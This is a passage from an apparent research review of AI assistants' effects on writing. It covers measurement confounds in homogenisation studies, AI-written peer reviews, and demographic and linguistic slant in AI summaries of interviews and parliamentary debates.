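The most serious challenge to real-world evidence of homogenisation concerns how researchers measure it. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on a Reddit forum had become more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments had changed much less. With the type of embedding used in that study, longer texts look more similar regardless of content. When they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, the replacements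 reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups. Once they controlled for length, the difference disappeared.

They found the same problem in 575,000 answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Answers on technical sites grew longer after ChatGPT's release, and this alone made the sites seem to become more uniform.

This does not discredit every study of homogenisation. Liu and Shu reviewed 31 of them and found the risk concentrated in certain older types of embedding and in comparisons over time. Experiments like that of Agarwal and colleagues, which compare groups writing at the same time and use a more suitable embedding, are much less at risk. Sourati and colleagues measured variation in complexity instead of cosine similarity, so the criticism does not apply directly to their trends. Text length could still affect them, because short texts give noisier complexity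 scores. The evidence that assistants make texts more alike is therefore strong from experiments and weaker for the internet as a whole.

Research writing shows how far the trend might go. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) examined traces of authors' native languages in research abstracts. The traces were weaker in the AI era than before it, and having one model rewrite every abstract weakened them by more than that difference. The effect of full rewriting is an upper limit on the current effect, since not all researchers use AI and those who do seldom have it rewrite everything. It also shows how much of the remaining variety depends on people continuing to use AI selectively.

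Professional judgements may also be changing. A detection tool classed 21% of the peer reviews for a major machine learning conference in 2026 as AI-generated, although the rules forbade this. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers that each had one human and one AI review. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and the human reviews 4.13. The paper's abstract describes the gap as a full point, which its results don't support. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity, while AI reviews were more than twice as likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work. Differences between the papers can't explain these results, because both reviews were of the same paper, but reviewers who break the rules may also judge papers differently. If many reviewers delegate the task, authors will start writing to meet the model's criteria.

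### Who gets lost in a summary

Writers can compare an assistant's rewrite with their own draft, but people often read a summary because they don't have time for the original, so they are unlikely to notice what is missing. The best studies of slant in AI summaries cover interviews and parliamentary debates rather than office email or meetings, but summarizing any of these requires deciding whose points to keep.

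For *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists rated AI summaries of people's accounts of their own lives. They generally found summaries of white people and women more faithful than those of other groups, and they found more harmful stereotypes in summaries of Black people and men. The summaries of one interview consistently left out the death of the person's brother, and another summary mentioned a father's murder matter-of-factly. The models included two small ones, with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, so current office assistants may do better. But more accurate summaries may not be kinder, since the larger of these two models was more faithful while the smaller portrayed people more warmly.

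*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examined whether AI summaries of European Parliament debates attributed the right positions, arguments and proposals to each speaker. The summaries were less faithful to speakers of languages with less training text, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official translations. An office that translates everything into English before summarising a meeting may therefore still misrepresent some of its staff.

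How faithfully the summaries conveyed a speaker's points also depended on when the person spoke. Summarising in stages reduced this problem but revealed differences between political parties that the problem had hidden. A vendor that corrects one slant in its meeting summaries should therefore test for the others again. For the warehouse, a useful test would put the same objection to Saturday shifts at different points in a thread, under different names and in different kinds of English, and count how often the manager's summary mentions it.
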